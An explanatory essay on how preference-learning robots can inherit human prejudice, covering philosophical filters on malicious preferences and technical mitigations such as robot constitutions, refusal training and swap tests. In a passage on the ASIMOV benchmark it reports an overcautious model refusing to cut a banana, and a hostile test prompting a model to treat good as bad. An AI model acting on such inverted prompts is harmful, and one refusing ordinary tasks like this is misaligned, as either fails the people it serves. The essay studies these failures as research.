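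The rule is a poor defence against prejudice, even though it reduces Maria's influence when her stereotype proves false. She loses influence over everything the robot does, including how it makes her coffee. The robot also has to observe whether the couriers are honest, and it can't do that if it starts by following her wishes and leaves them all on the step. Critch and Russell assume that the owners have already considered each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they suggest research on helping people share information first. It would be kinder to tell Maria the true rate of theft than to let her lose influence by being wrong about it.

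The rule also gives weight only to the people the robot already serves, so the couriers gain none even if they prove Maria wrong on every visit. And it rewards accurate prediction regardless of what a person wants to do with it. If Maria disliked people from the region but predicted their behaviour as well as her son did, she would keep her half of the weight.

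## Should a robot serve preferences that are themselves prejudiced?

Suppose Maria's robot has ruled out habit and error and correctly concluded that she wants couriers from one region treated worse than other couriers. People who hear about learned objectives often expect the robot to start disliking those couriers itself. In *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, an online discussion, a reader of Russell's book worries that a machine that learns from human behaviour will pick up lying, stealing and cheating, much as children learn bad things from their parents.

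Russell argues in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a robot can learn what people want without wanting it too, just as it can learn that someone wants coffee without wanting coffee itself. He adds in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a suitably designed machine would not behave like the people it observed even if they were sadistic demons.

This is true of a robot in an assistance game, but not of an imitation learner, which copies its demonstrators by design, or of a language model that reproduces associations from its training text. It also would not be true of a machine with motives modelled on people's own. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores that approach and lists as one possible failure that the machine cares about the wrong set of beings (the wrong "moral circle").

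Even in an assistance game, the courier may go without coffee, because the robot serves Maria's preferences and she prefers him to stay on the step.

Russell has never claimed that robots should serve every preference. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he wrote that some people are plain evil and "should be neither helped nor emulated". The design of an assistance game already keeps the robot from emulating them. Keeping it from helping them takes an additional rule, because Russell's three principles require the machine to satisfy people's preferences, with no exception for cruel ones.

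### When a majority gains from exclusion

Counting everyone's preferences would not reliably supply that rule. The courier's wish for a hot drink would weigh against Maria's wish to deny him one, but the result would depend on how many people held each preference and how much they stood to gain or lose. Suppose ten people live in a block of flats where a robot runs the common room. Seven of them would each gain 1 if the robot shut out the other three, who would each lose 2. The gains add up to 7 and the losses to 6, so a robot that maximises the total would shut the three out.

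The seven gain only the satisfaction of seeing the three shut out. If the robot ignores that satisfaction, exclusion totals −6, so the door stays open.

A mild dislike can outweigh almost any harm if enough people share it. Exclusion would break even with six people in the majority instead of seven, and would win by 64 with seventy.

Some people do have such preferences. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games, including Joy of Destruction, that test whether people will make others worse off even if they lose out themselves. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

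### Which preferences to leave out

John Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's preferences, but his *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", because his hostile feelings don't count.

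Harsanyi notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the contrary view. Smart held that even a sadist's pleasure was good in itself, and that sadism was bad because of the suffering it caused. Harsanyi also admits that he has no general test for which interests are legitimate, and leaves the question for another occasion.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out much more. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose again that the last cup of coffee is worth 4 to Maria's guest and 6 to the courier. If five relatives would each gain 1 from seeing the guest have it, the total for the guest rises to 9 and the courier loses. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the total includes both the guest's wish for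 coffee and other people's wish that he should have it. His objection applies even if the relatives are fond of the guest and have nothing against the courier.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nobody counts twice in the sum, since each relative has one preference, which is added once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. But Dworkin still has a point, because making the courier's share depend on what other people think of him is hard to reconcile with treating him as an equal.

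Dworkin doubted that anyone could separate personal from external preferences in practice, so he relied on rights, which block certain decisions even when the total of people's preferences favours them. Robert Goodin's 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences" defends cleaning up the preferences before adding them up. A robot's designers could do either. A rule against turning people away because of their group works even if the robot hasn't inferred why Maria wants the courier outside, but it covers only the kinds of treatment the designers thought to list. Removing her dislike from the objective would affect everything the robot does, including how quickly it answers the bell, but the robot would first have to detect the dislike.

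### Four prejudices in one formula

Russell's proposal is the easiest to write as a formula. *Human Compatible* divides what a person wants into their own well-being and their concern for the well-being of others:

U_i = w_i + Σ c_ij w_j

Here w_i is person i's own well-being, such as warmth, food and safety. The number c_ij measures how much i cares about person j, and the sum runs over everyone except i. If c_ij is 0.5, i would give up as much as half a unit of well-being for j to gain one. If it is zero, i doesn't care about j. If it is negative, i gains from j's losses, which Russell calls negative altruism. In his 2019 lecture slides, Russell says to "zero out" such preferences. In the book, he suggests only that designers cautiously bias robots against them.

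A robot that adds up everyone's U gives each person's well-being a weight of 1 plus the sum of other people's concern for them. In the common room, each of the seven gains 1 when the three lose 2 each, so their c towards each of the three is −1/6. This gives each of the three a weight of 1 − 7/6 = −1/6. Because the weight is negative, the robot can raise the total by harming the three in any way, such as pouring away their coffee. Setting the negative values of c to zero restores their weight to 1.

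Other kinds of prejudice could also lead the robot to lock the door. The table shows the total gain from exclusion for four of them, and the robot shuts the three out whenever that total is positive.

| Why the seven favour exclusion | No filter | Negative concern set to zero | All concern for others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | +1 | −6 | −6 |
| Weaker concern for the other group | +1.9 | +1.9 | −1.8 |
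| Wish to avoid contact | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| False belief that the three steal | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Russell's filter removes only malice, so it leaves in weaker concern for the other group, which involves no ill will. Suppose all ten residents care at 0.5 about each member of their own group and at 0.1 about each member of the other. Each of the seven has a weight of 4.3, because six people care about them at 0.5 and three at 0.1. Each of the three has a weight of 2.7. If shutting out the three gave each of the seven extra space worth 0.6, the weighted gains would be about 18.1 and the weighted losses 16.2, so the robot would shut them out. Without the weights, the gains would be 4.2 and the losses 6. Both groups are equally partial to their own members, but the smaller group loses because it has fewer people to care about its members.

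Other residents may not mind how the three fare as long as they don't have to sit near them. If the three's company lowers the comfort of each of the seven by 1, the prejudice affects w, the residents' own well-being, and no filter on c can remove it. Russell mentions but sets aside a dispute about whether people's own well-being can be neatly separated from their concern for others. That dispute matters a great deal when preferences are prejudiced. Dworkin discussed a white student who prefers white classmates. The preference is personal in form, since it concerns the student's own company, but Dworkin regarded it as parasitic on contempt for Black people.

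A false belief can also lead to exclusion. If each of the seven expects to lose 1 through theft, excluding the three seems to be worth +1, even if the seven wish them well. A robot that knows the three have never stolen anything would calculate −6 by correcting the false belief, without filtering out any preference.

The filter may even miss ill will when someone also has kinder feelings. Suppose i cares about j but also envies him, losing e for every unit by which j is better off:

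U_i = w_i + c w_j − e(w_j − w_i) = (1 + e) w_i + (c − e) w_j

With c at 0.5 and e at 0.3, this person makes the same choices as someone who has no envy and a concern of about 0.15. The robot therefore infers a small positive concern and removes nothing. Russell acknowledges the two are hard to tell apart, and he thinks envy and pride are much more common than sadism. He is also unsure whether a robot should ignore them, since they may be essential to self-esteem. This matters for prejudice because, as he notes, some psychologists believe people's self-esteem depends partly on how their group ranks against others.

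### Losing sympathy along with malice

Removing all concern for others from the preferences a robot serves, as Dworkin's argument suggests, would protect the three from the majority's greater warmth towards its own members, but it would also remove all kindness. It would not address false beliefs or the wish to avoid contact unless designers also removed personal preferences that grow out of contempt.

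Suppose the last slice of cake would give Maria 3 units of enjoyment and her son 2, but she values his enjoyment twice as much as her own. They would both rather he had it. A robot that ignores all concern for others compares 3 with 2 and gives the slice to Maria, which violates the condition in Harsanyi's theorem that the robot must follow unanimous preferences.

Removing only negative concern can also violate that condition. Two feuding neighbours might each accept a power cut so long as the other suffers it too. The robot would refuse to arrange one, and few people would object.

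Fair-minded residents would also lose their influence. If one of the seven came to want the three treated decently, the robot would ignore that wish along with the other residents' malice. The three would then be protected only if their own losses were large enough.

Even the narrower filter can remove something useful. A householder who wants a burglar to lose what he stole has a negative concern for the burglar, at least for the moment. Edge distinguishes plain spite from the punishment of people who break social norms, but the formula uses one number for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* discusses the danger that others could more easily exploit a system without spite, but does not currently conclude that this makes reducing spite harmful overall.

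### Family and group

Maria may care about her son with a weight of 0.5 and about a courier with a weight of 0.1. These are the same numbers as in the partial common room, but hardly anyone would call her prejudiced, because the difference comes from her relationship with her son, not from the courier's group.

A robot could therefore let concern vary with personal relationships but not with group membership. To apply this rule, it might compare how much Maria cares about two couriers she has never met. If she cares less about the one with a regional accent, her relationship to him can't be the reason.

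Some favouritism falls between these cases. Migrants from one village may help one another find work, and members of a persecuted minority may look after their own. They would say, with some justification, that shared hardship has created a relationship. There is also a reason to worry more about solidarity in large groups, because under the formula it adds more to each member's weight. In the common room, a concern of 0.5 within each group adds 3 to each majority member's weight and only 1 to each minority member's.

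Loyalty to an owner raises a similar difficulty. Russell suggests that a robot will need some loyalty to the person who bought it, perhaps related to how much they paid. Tying loyalty to payment would give richer owners more influence over how robots treat everyone else.

### What people would want if they knew more

Harsanyi deals with false beliefs by idealising people's preferences. His 1977 essay distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Only the true preferences enter his sum. He still treats the person's own wants as the final test of what is good for them.

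Harsanyi later called these informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His example is a man named Ron who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is better than medicine A. If Ron knew the facts, he would want A. Similarly, residents who lock the common room for fear of theft want their belongings to be safe, and if the three are honest, the residents don't need to lock the door for that.

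Harsanyi also describes dislikes that are not based on any belief. Someone who resents a bad teacher may, many years later, dislike a stranger whose looks or accent recall that teacher, which Harsanyi says obviously makes no sense. Maria recognises couriers from the region by their accent, so her dislike could have a similar origin, and she might give it up if she realised this. Russell likewise writes that people's wants may rest on prejudice or fear of the unknown, and thinks a tactful robot could point this out. He compares such wants to firmly disliking durian, a strong-smelling fruit, without ever having tasted it.

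A prejudiced person who regrets the prejudice is easier to help. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who has decided after careful thought to quit but often can't resist. He argues that we should treat that decision as the addict's real preference. If Maria said she was ashamed of how she treats the courier, the robot could treat him well without overruling her.

But Maria may not be ashamed. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences separately because he accepted that they can be someone's true preferences. Two people who know the same facts can still have different preferences because of their innate drives, their experiences and social influences, such as growing up among people who despise a region. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) thinks people probably form some of their preferences by a process like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting preferences that would explain the behaviour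 of those around them. If Maria learned her dislike that way, accurate theft statistics might change her opinion of the couriers' honesty but not her wish to keep them outside.

The robot also can't observe what Maria would want if she were better informed. Harsanyi suggests working it out from her actual preferences and from what other knowledgeable people want. This is a good way to choose a medicine, but in a town where most well-informed people dislike the region, it would confirm the prejudice. Harsanyi adds that anyone who estimates another person's informed preferences must rely on their own best information, which may be wrong. Two robots with different information could therefore attribute different wishes to Maria. On a larger scale, *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) warns that an altruist who acts for society but misjudges its preferences becomes a dictator.

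The victims' preferences may need correcting as well. Gabriel points out that preferences adapt to circumstances, so they are an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve. After years of exclusion, the three residents might expect so little of the common room that they would report a loss of only 0.5 each. Filtering all the ill will out of the majority's preferences would not correct that figure. If unlocking the door still inconvenienced each of the seven by 0.3, it would stay locked, because their total of 2.1 would exceed the three residents' total of 1.5.

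### Who decides what counts as prejudice?

Someone has to choose what a filter removes, so critics object that filtering brings back the designers' values, which learning was supposed to replace. The reader in *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* makes this argument against Russell's principle that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about what people want. If laws and ethics limit what the machine takes from behaviour, the reader says, behaviour is only one source among many. In his reply to Gardels, Russell himself objects to the idea that alignment means putting values into machines.

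The critics are right that a filter contains a moral judgement. Behaviour can show the robot that Maria dislikes the courier, but not whether the robot should act on her dislike. But leaving out the filter is also a moral judgement, and so is giving everyone's preferences equal weight. Designers who remove malice add an assumption that most people share, and if they publish it, others can dispute it, which is better than leaving a judgement hidden in the training data.

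Designers face harder judgements as they filter out more kinds of preference. Setting negative concern to zero requires no list of groups or prejudices, so people from different cultures could accept it even if they disagree about much else. To deal with weaker concern or the wish to avoid contact, designers must decide which differences in treatment are acceptable. For example, serving the oldest guest first is good manners in many homes, but serving men first is good manners in some homes and discrimination in others.

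Russell worried about imposing culturally relative limits on what people may want, and suggested a test based on the philosopher Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. An objective that gives other people's well-being zero or negative value is inconsistent, in the sense that nobody would achieve much if everyone acted on it. This test rules out general malice and complete selfishness, but it less clearly rules out prejudice, because people who all favour their own group may do quite well. In the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, highly prejudiced agents could cooperate about as much as agents with little prejudice.

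The philosopher R. M. Hare used a more demanding test in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*. He asks whether people would accept a rule for all cases, including those in which they are the victims. The seven would have to agree that others could lock them out if they belonged to the smaller group, and most would presumably refuse. Hare accepted elsewhere that a fanatic might sincerely agree.

Moral standards also change over time. Harsanyi observes that most people raised in slave-holding or caste societies claimed a clear intuition that their society's practices were right. Russell wants machines to follow the current preferences of living people, rather than a single idealised set or those of designers who may be long dead, so that the machines can keep up with moral change. He thinks later generations may be appalled by how people now treat animals. A list of prejudices written today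 would probably leave that out. But a robot that filtered out no preferences would, in a slave-holding society, have given weight to the owners' wish to keep slaves.

### Refusing to help

Paternalism strictly means protecting people from themselves, and a robot that gives the courier coffee is protecting someone else, though Maria might still call any such filter paternalistic. The charge fits idealised preferences better, because the robot then replaces what Maria asks for with what it thinks she would want. Heath (1988) argues in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that Harsanyi's exclusion of choices made rashly or in strong excitement makes his theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

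Harsanyi offers a partial reply. He thinks people are generally free to refuse to help with something they consider bad for the person who wants it, but that using force to prevent it needs a much stronger justification. For example, someone can refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink without having the right to stop him drinking. The same distinction is useful when a third person could be harmed. Maria's robot could refuse to send the courier away and still let her do it herself.

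This also helps answer why we should allow people to have aims that we would forbid in machines, a question raised in *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*. If a robot declines to act on Maria's prejudice, she is still as free to act on it herself as she was before she bought the robot.

Refusal is less neutral when the robot answers the door on its own, because even doing nothing affects whether the courier gets coffee or stays in the cold. If the robot waits for Maria's instructions, her dislike determines who gets coffee. If it treats all couriers alike, it uses her coffee in a way she doesn't want. Equal treatment seems the better default, because Maria can go to the door herself, while the courier can't instruct the robot.

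## What reduces the transfer of prejudice, and how well does it work?

Designers who want Maria's robot to treat all couriers alike can act when they collect demonstrations, when they train the robot, when it chooses an action and when they test it. Most of the methods are early work that researchers have tried in simulation or on standard datasets. Apparently nobody has published a trial in which one of them made a physical robot treat people more equally.

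### Choosing better demonstrations

Designers can start by recording a wider range of people. In *Feminist Perspective on Robot Learning Processes*, Hurtado and Mejía (2022) argue for diversity in the data and in the teams that build and test robots, because people with similar backgrounds can overlook the same problems.

More demonstrators help if their prejudices differ. Suppose the advice office records ten receptionists. Six put group A first on 70% of mornings, and the other four put group B first on 70%. Across all the recordings, A goes first 54% of the time. A robot that copies those proportions would be nearly even-handed, but one that takes the most likely action would still put A first every morning.

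Designers can also record more deliberate behaviour, since people's hurried choices tend to be more biased. They could film the receptionist on quiet days, or let him review the recordings and mark the choices he regrets. This takes longer, and it doesn't correct prejudices he still holds after thinking them over.

Deleting people's group from the data is easier, but their addresses can still reveal it. Suppose 90% of group A live north of the river, 90% of group B live south of it, and the office's records include visitors' addresses. The two visitors live on opposite sides on 82% of mornings, and the northerner has gone first on about 70% of those. A robot that takes the most likely action will always put the northerner first, and will choose at random when both visitors live on the same side. The visitor from group A will then go first on 90% of mornings, compared with 70% under the receptionist.

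Without the labels, this is also hard to notice. Londoño and colleagues still think it is usually good practice to keep sensitive details out of training unless an expert has a valid reason to include them. Designers can follow this advice and store the labels separately for testing.

Cleaning the data can also miss associations that arise during training. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested SteerViT, a program that highlights the part of a picture that a phrase describes. They showed it grids of four people who differed only in perceived race. It picked out the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often when given phrases about crime than when given phrases about occupations (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2). The words "criminal" and "thief" do not appear in the 2.3 million phrases its developers used to train its highlighting, so deleting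 phrases that contained those words would have removed nothing.

The captions may explain another of the program's biases. Neutral words such as "person" referred to a man in 63% of the training captions that used them. When shown two men and two women, the program picked a man as "the person" 84.6% of the time. More balanced captions might reduce that figure, though the program also exaggerated the imbalance in the captions it learned from.

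### Learning to beat the demonstrator

In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) train a learner to beat the demonstrator's decisions rather than imitate them. The designers list several measures of error and unfairness, such as the share of wrong decisions and the gap between two groups' approval rates. The learner beats a set of decisions if it does at least as well on every measure, and it is trained to beat as many sets as possible.

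Training needs a smoother goal than winning or losing, so the method calculates a penalty for each measure:

penalty = max(0, α(f_learner − f_demonstrator) + 1)

Here f is the measure, with lower values being better, and the penalty disappears once the learner's lead reaches 1/α. Suppose the receptionist's decisions have a gap of 0.40 between the groups, and α is 10. A robot with a gap of 0.35 has a penalty of 0.5, and a robot with a gap of 0.30 has none. Training reduces the total of these penalties and also adjusts α. Nobody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given improvement in fairness.

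Memarrast and colleagues tested the method on two standard datasets. The learner used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and criminal records to predict whether people would reoffend. The decisions it had to improve on were made by existing fairness programs, not by people. In some tests the researchers made those programs worse by randomly changing 20% of the outcomes and group labels in their training data.

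The learner beat 96% to 100% of the sets of decisions on accuracy and three measures of fairness at once. On the unaltered census data, the best rival method beat 42%. But on the unaltered criminal records, two simpler methods also beat every set, so the learner's advantage depends on the data.

A robot can be less prejudiced than a very prejudiced receptionist and still be prejudiced. In the example above, training would stop penalising the robot's gap once it fell to 0.30. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the people making the decisions mean well but make mistakes. The method also does not account for any kind of unfairness that the designers leave off the list, and it requires the right answers, which at the advice office would be how much help each visitor needed.

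### Penalising unequal service

A designer can also put a penalty for bias into the robot's reward. *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did this for a simulated robot waiter. It considered four faults: ignoring a customer, responding from an unsuitable distance, responding late, and coming within half a metre. The score for each fault is the difference between its rate among members of a group and its rate among everyone else. For example, if the robot ignored 8% of older customers and 3% of others, the score would be 0.05.

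Twenty-four volunteers answered questions about the robot's behaviour. According to the paper's abstract, they also helped generate 1,000 service demonstrations, but according to its evaluation section, the researchers simulated these records. The researchers trained a bias detector on the simulated data and halved the robot's reward whenever the detector classified the robot as biased.

Zhu and colleagues tried this with two standard training methods. The average score fell from 0.104 to 0.082 with one and from 0.093 to 0.066 with the other. But with the first method, the score for coming dangerously close rose from 0.079 to 0.147. The average still improved because the other three scores fell. Designers can give the more dangerous faults a heavier penalty, but the researchers weighted all four equally.

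The customers were simulated too, and the robot received each one's race, gender, age, disability and skin colour. A real robot would have to work with camera images. The analysis also left out sexism, because the simulated records didn't include it.

Designers can't foresee every situation, so a robot may need correcting after it starts work. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, propose a framework for robots that move among people. The robot first learns social conventions, such as how much space to leave. Once it is in use, a second process checks its decisions for systematic bias and updates the model if it finds any. At the advice office, this process might detect that visitors from group B had waited longer all month than other visitors with the same needs.

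Hurtado and colleagues present the concept, possible ways to build it and three case studies, but no trial that measures its effect. Monitoring requires a definition of unfairness and some information about which groups people belong to, and the researchers consider a single definition for all robots impractical. Relearning could also introduce new prejudices if the robot learns from whoever happens to be around, as Microsoft's Tay did.

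Monitoring would have to catch patterns like the one reported in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026). OpenAI models chose the route for a robot that took documents to human resources staff. Over 100 runs, they consistently sent it to the same woman, perhaps because her age, gender and background made her seem more experienced. Each choice looks reasonable, but together they gave her an unfair share of the work. The paper proposes a measure of how such burdens are distributed and a privacy-based remedy.

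### Written rules for robots

Language models can follow rules written in ordinary English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of such rules a robot constitution. The list goes at the start of the model's prompt, and the model checks whether an instruction would break any of its rules.

The researchers had AI models write most of the rules. Given a photograph of an ordinary room, one model suggests a dangerous change, such as putting a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator draws it. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Software combines thousands of rules into a shorter list, leaving out repetitions and conflicts. Another process searches for situations where a rule would give a bad result, then amends the rule. For instance,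 a rule against injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues created the ASIMOV benchmark to test the constitutions. The model reads a description of a situation and an instruction, then judges whether the instruction is undesirable. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people's answers. In the hostile test, the researchers prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey its constitution if it had one.

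| Rules | Normal test | Hostile test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Generated constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% includes the hostile test. In normal use, the same constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the model without rules judged whether an instruction was undesirable, while the models with rules judged whether it broke one.

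The hostile test is still informative about prejudice because it shows how much a rule depends on the model's own values. One very general constitution, based on what a good person would do, scored 88.8% in the normal test but 61.3% in the hostile one. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules are more robust because they leave less to interpretation. By the same reasoning, "serve visitors in order of arrival" is much harder to distort than "treat visitors with respect", which relies on the model's idea of respect.

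One of the generated constitutions includes the rule "I shall not make assumptions based on limited data or personal biases." The benchmark mostly concerns physical harm, so it doesn't show whether this rule would change whom a robot serves first. Checking instructions one at a time also can't detect most discrimination, because helping a visitor from group A first breaks no rule on any one occasion. A useful rule would have to refer to the robot's past choices, for example by requiring it to alternate between visitors with equal needs.

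Rules can also make a robot less useful. During a live demonstration, the model rejected cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution and adapt it to the place where the robot will work. They also suggest that people could vote on what is desirable, but the resulting rules could reflect the majority's prejudice.

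Instructions alone may also fail to remove bias from a model. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports bias in programs written by every language model tested, with scores from 28.3% to 60.6%, and concludes that simple prompt changes cannot neutralise it. This matters for robots because some language models control them by writing code.

Later versions of ASIMOV concentrate on physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which includes questions such as whether a robot should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every leading model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

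The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe actions. Parada doesn't mention discrimination in the announcement. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the reasoning model complies with its content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but those policies cover things like hate speech and don't address whom a robot serves first.

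### Refusing and asking

SteerViT can't refuse a command such as "point to the criminal". It always divides 100% of its attention among the parts of the picture, so it points somewhere even if the phrase describes nothing in the picture.

Azizi and colleagues built SafeSteer by adding an output that means "none of these" to the program and training it to use that output for absent objects and for traits that a picture can't show, such as religion or criminality. They also trained it to divide its attention evenly when a phrase gave no reason to prefer anyone. They measured refusal as the chance that the program is more inclined to refuse a randomly chosen improper request than a randomly chosen proper one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scored 0.52, and SafeSteer scored 0.997.

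SafeSteer is less reliable than that near-perfect score suggests. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, it refused 99.8% of the sensitive words it had trained on but only 62% of those it hadn't. On real photographs, it refused 49% of requests to pick out someone by an invisible trait, and it never refused unfamiliar words about nationality or migration. But it didn't refuse any of the benchmark's proper requests, such as "the police officer" when an officer was visible. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, refused 82% of the sensitive requests but also 51% of the requests for people in visible occupations.

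Teaching the program to refuse did not make its other choices fair. When asked to find "the man" among four women of different races, the original program chose the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A version trained only to refuse still chose her 69.9% of the time. Adding the training in even-handedness reduced this to 29.4%. The same training worked less well on crowded real photographs, where the extra tendency to link crime words with Black people fell only from 2.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

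Asking for help is often better than refusing, but the robot needs some signal that it should ask. Azizi and colleagues found that low confidence was a fairly good sign that an object was missing and a poorer sign that a request relied on a stereotype. Designers can therefore require the robot to ask some questions every time, such as how urgent a visitor's problem is.

It also matters whom the robot asks. If it asks the receptionist who should go first, he will pass on the same prejudice, this time as an explicit instruction.

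### Swapping only the person's group

The most direct way to test a robot for discrimination is to change only a person's group and compare what the robot does. *Encoding Inequity* (2025) describes such a test for care robots, in which the researchers varied age, gender, race, disability and other characteristics in a language model's prompts. Azizi and colleagues did the same with pictures of four people in a grid, and moved each person through every position in case the program favoured one corner.

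Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 scenes at the advice office twice, changing only the visitor's group. The robot serves the visitor within five minutes in 540 scenes when the visitor is from group A and in 500 when the visitor is from group B. The difference is 4 percentage points. If the two sets of scenes were unrelated, its standard error would be

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

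The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, would run from −0.4 to 8.4 points, so chance could explain the difference. But each scene appears in both sets, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the robot serves both versions of the visitor promptly in 480 scenes and neither in 440. In 60 scenes it is prompt only for the visitor from group A, and in 20 only for the visitor from group B. The standard error is then

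√(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.009

The interval now runs from about 2.3 to 5.7 points, which is good evidence that the robot favours group A.

Even if the 80 scenes had split evenly, the interval around the estimated difference of zero would have extended about 1.8 points either way. Passing the test therefore shows only that any bias is probably small. Testers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept. They also need to allow for the number of comparisons they make. At the usual 5% level, 26 tests of a perfectly fair robot would produce 1.3 false alarms on average. Azizi and colleagues corrected their 26 main tests for this.

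A swap test can miss discrimination that works through details the test leaves unchanged. The robot that favours people from north of the river would pass if testers changed the visitors' group but not their addresses, yet it puts group A first on 90% of mornings. Changing the addresses too would reveal the effect, but testers might not think of it, so they should also compare how the robot treats the two groups in ordinary use.

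Ordinary accuracy tests can miss bias too. SteerViT recognised people's gender correctly at least 94% of the time for every race, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would pick the Black woman as "the man". Hurtado and Mejía also cite tests of how well a robot moved around people in which no women took part, so the results couldn't show whether women felt safe or comfortable near it.

### When measures of fairness conflict

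Comparing how a robot treats two groups requires a measure of fairness, and the common measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the advice office's robot decides who gets a same-day appointment. It sees 100 visitors from group A and 100 from group B, but urgent problems are more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors with urgent problems | 50 | 20 |
| Urgent visitors who get an appointment | 40 | 16 |
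| Other visitors who get an appointment | 10 | 16 |
| Share of all visitors who get an appointment | 50% | 32% |
| Share of urgent visitors who get an appointment | 80% | 80% |
| Share of other visitors who get an appointment | 20% | 20% |
| Share of appointments that go to urgent visitors | 80% | 50% |

*Equalised odds* requires the robot to give appointments to urgent visitors at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for non-urgent visitors. The robot meets this standard. *Demographic parity* requires the same share of each group to get appointments, and the robot fails because 50% of one group get them and 32% of the other. Londoño and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that accepts a gap if the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher one, but here it is 64%. *Predictive parity* requires, among other things, that the same share of each group's appointments go to urgent cases,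 and the robot fails that too.

Correcting either failure would make the robot break the standard it now meets. To make 80% of group B's appointments go to urgent cases while still helping the same 16 urgent visitors, the robot could give only four appointments to group B's non-urgent visitors. Their chance of getting one would fall to 5%, compared with 20% for non-urgent visitors from group A. To give both groups 50 appointments, the robot would have to give appointments to 18 more people in group B. Only four urgent visitors in that group are still without one, so at least 14 of the new appointments would go to people who could wait.

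Better predictions don't fully solve this. A robot that predicted perfectly would give appointments to all the urgent visitors and nobody else. That would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity, but 50% of group A and 20% of group B would get appointments. Memarrast and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no method can satisfy several common measures at once. The conflict in this example would disappear if urgent problems were equally common in both groups.

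Someone therefore has to choose a fairness measure. At the advice office, equalised odds seems the best starting point, because an urgent visitor who is turned away loses the most. That choice depends on accurate figures for urgent problems. If people from group B play down their problems because they have learned to expect little help, the true number of urgent problems may be well above 20, and the gap in appointments would be a useful warning of the undercount. But demographic parity can penalise good service. Londoño and colleagues give the example of a user with a disability who needs the robot to interact differently.

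### Who is answerable?

A robot has no legal duties, so the people and organisations that make and use it are responsible. Where discrimination law applies, it generally applies whether a person or a machine does the work. European Union law covers direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. It also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

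If groups A and B were ethnic groups, favouring addresses north of the river could be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it. The office could not excuse itself just because the designers had deleted the group labels or the robot had learned from the receptionist. A visitor who has waited too long may not know that others wait less, so the robot's records and test results could be essential evidence.

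The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also lets them use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, which helps with the problem that deleting labels creates. The classification depends largely on what a system is for, so deciding who is eligible for public benefits is on the high-risk list but pouring coffee is not. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk duties start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as machinery start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so the duties may start later.

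The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, deals mainly with health and safety, and discrimination law mostly doesn't apply inside Maria's home. How her robot treats callers will therefore depend largely on the default behaviour its manufacturer chooses and on whether she can change it.
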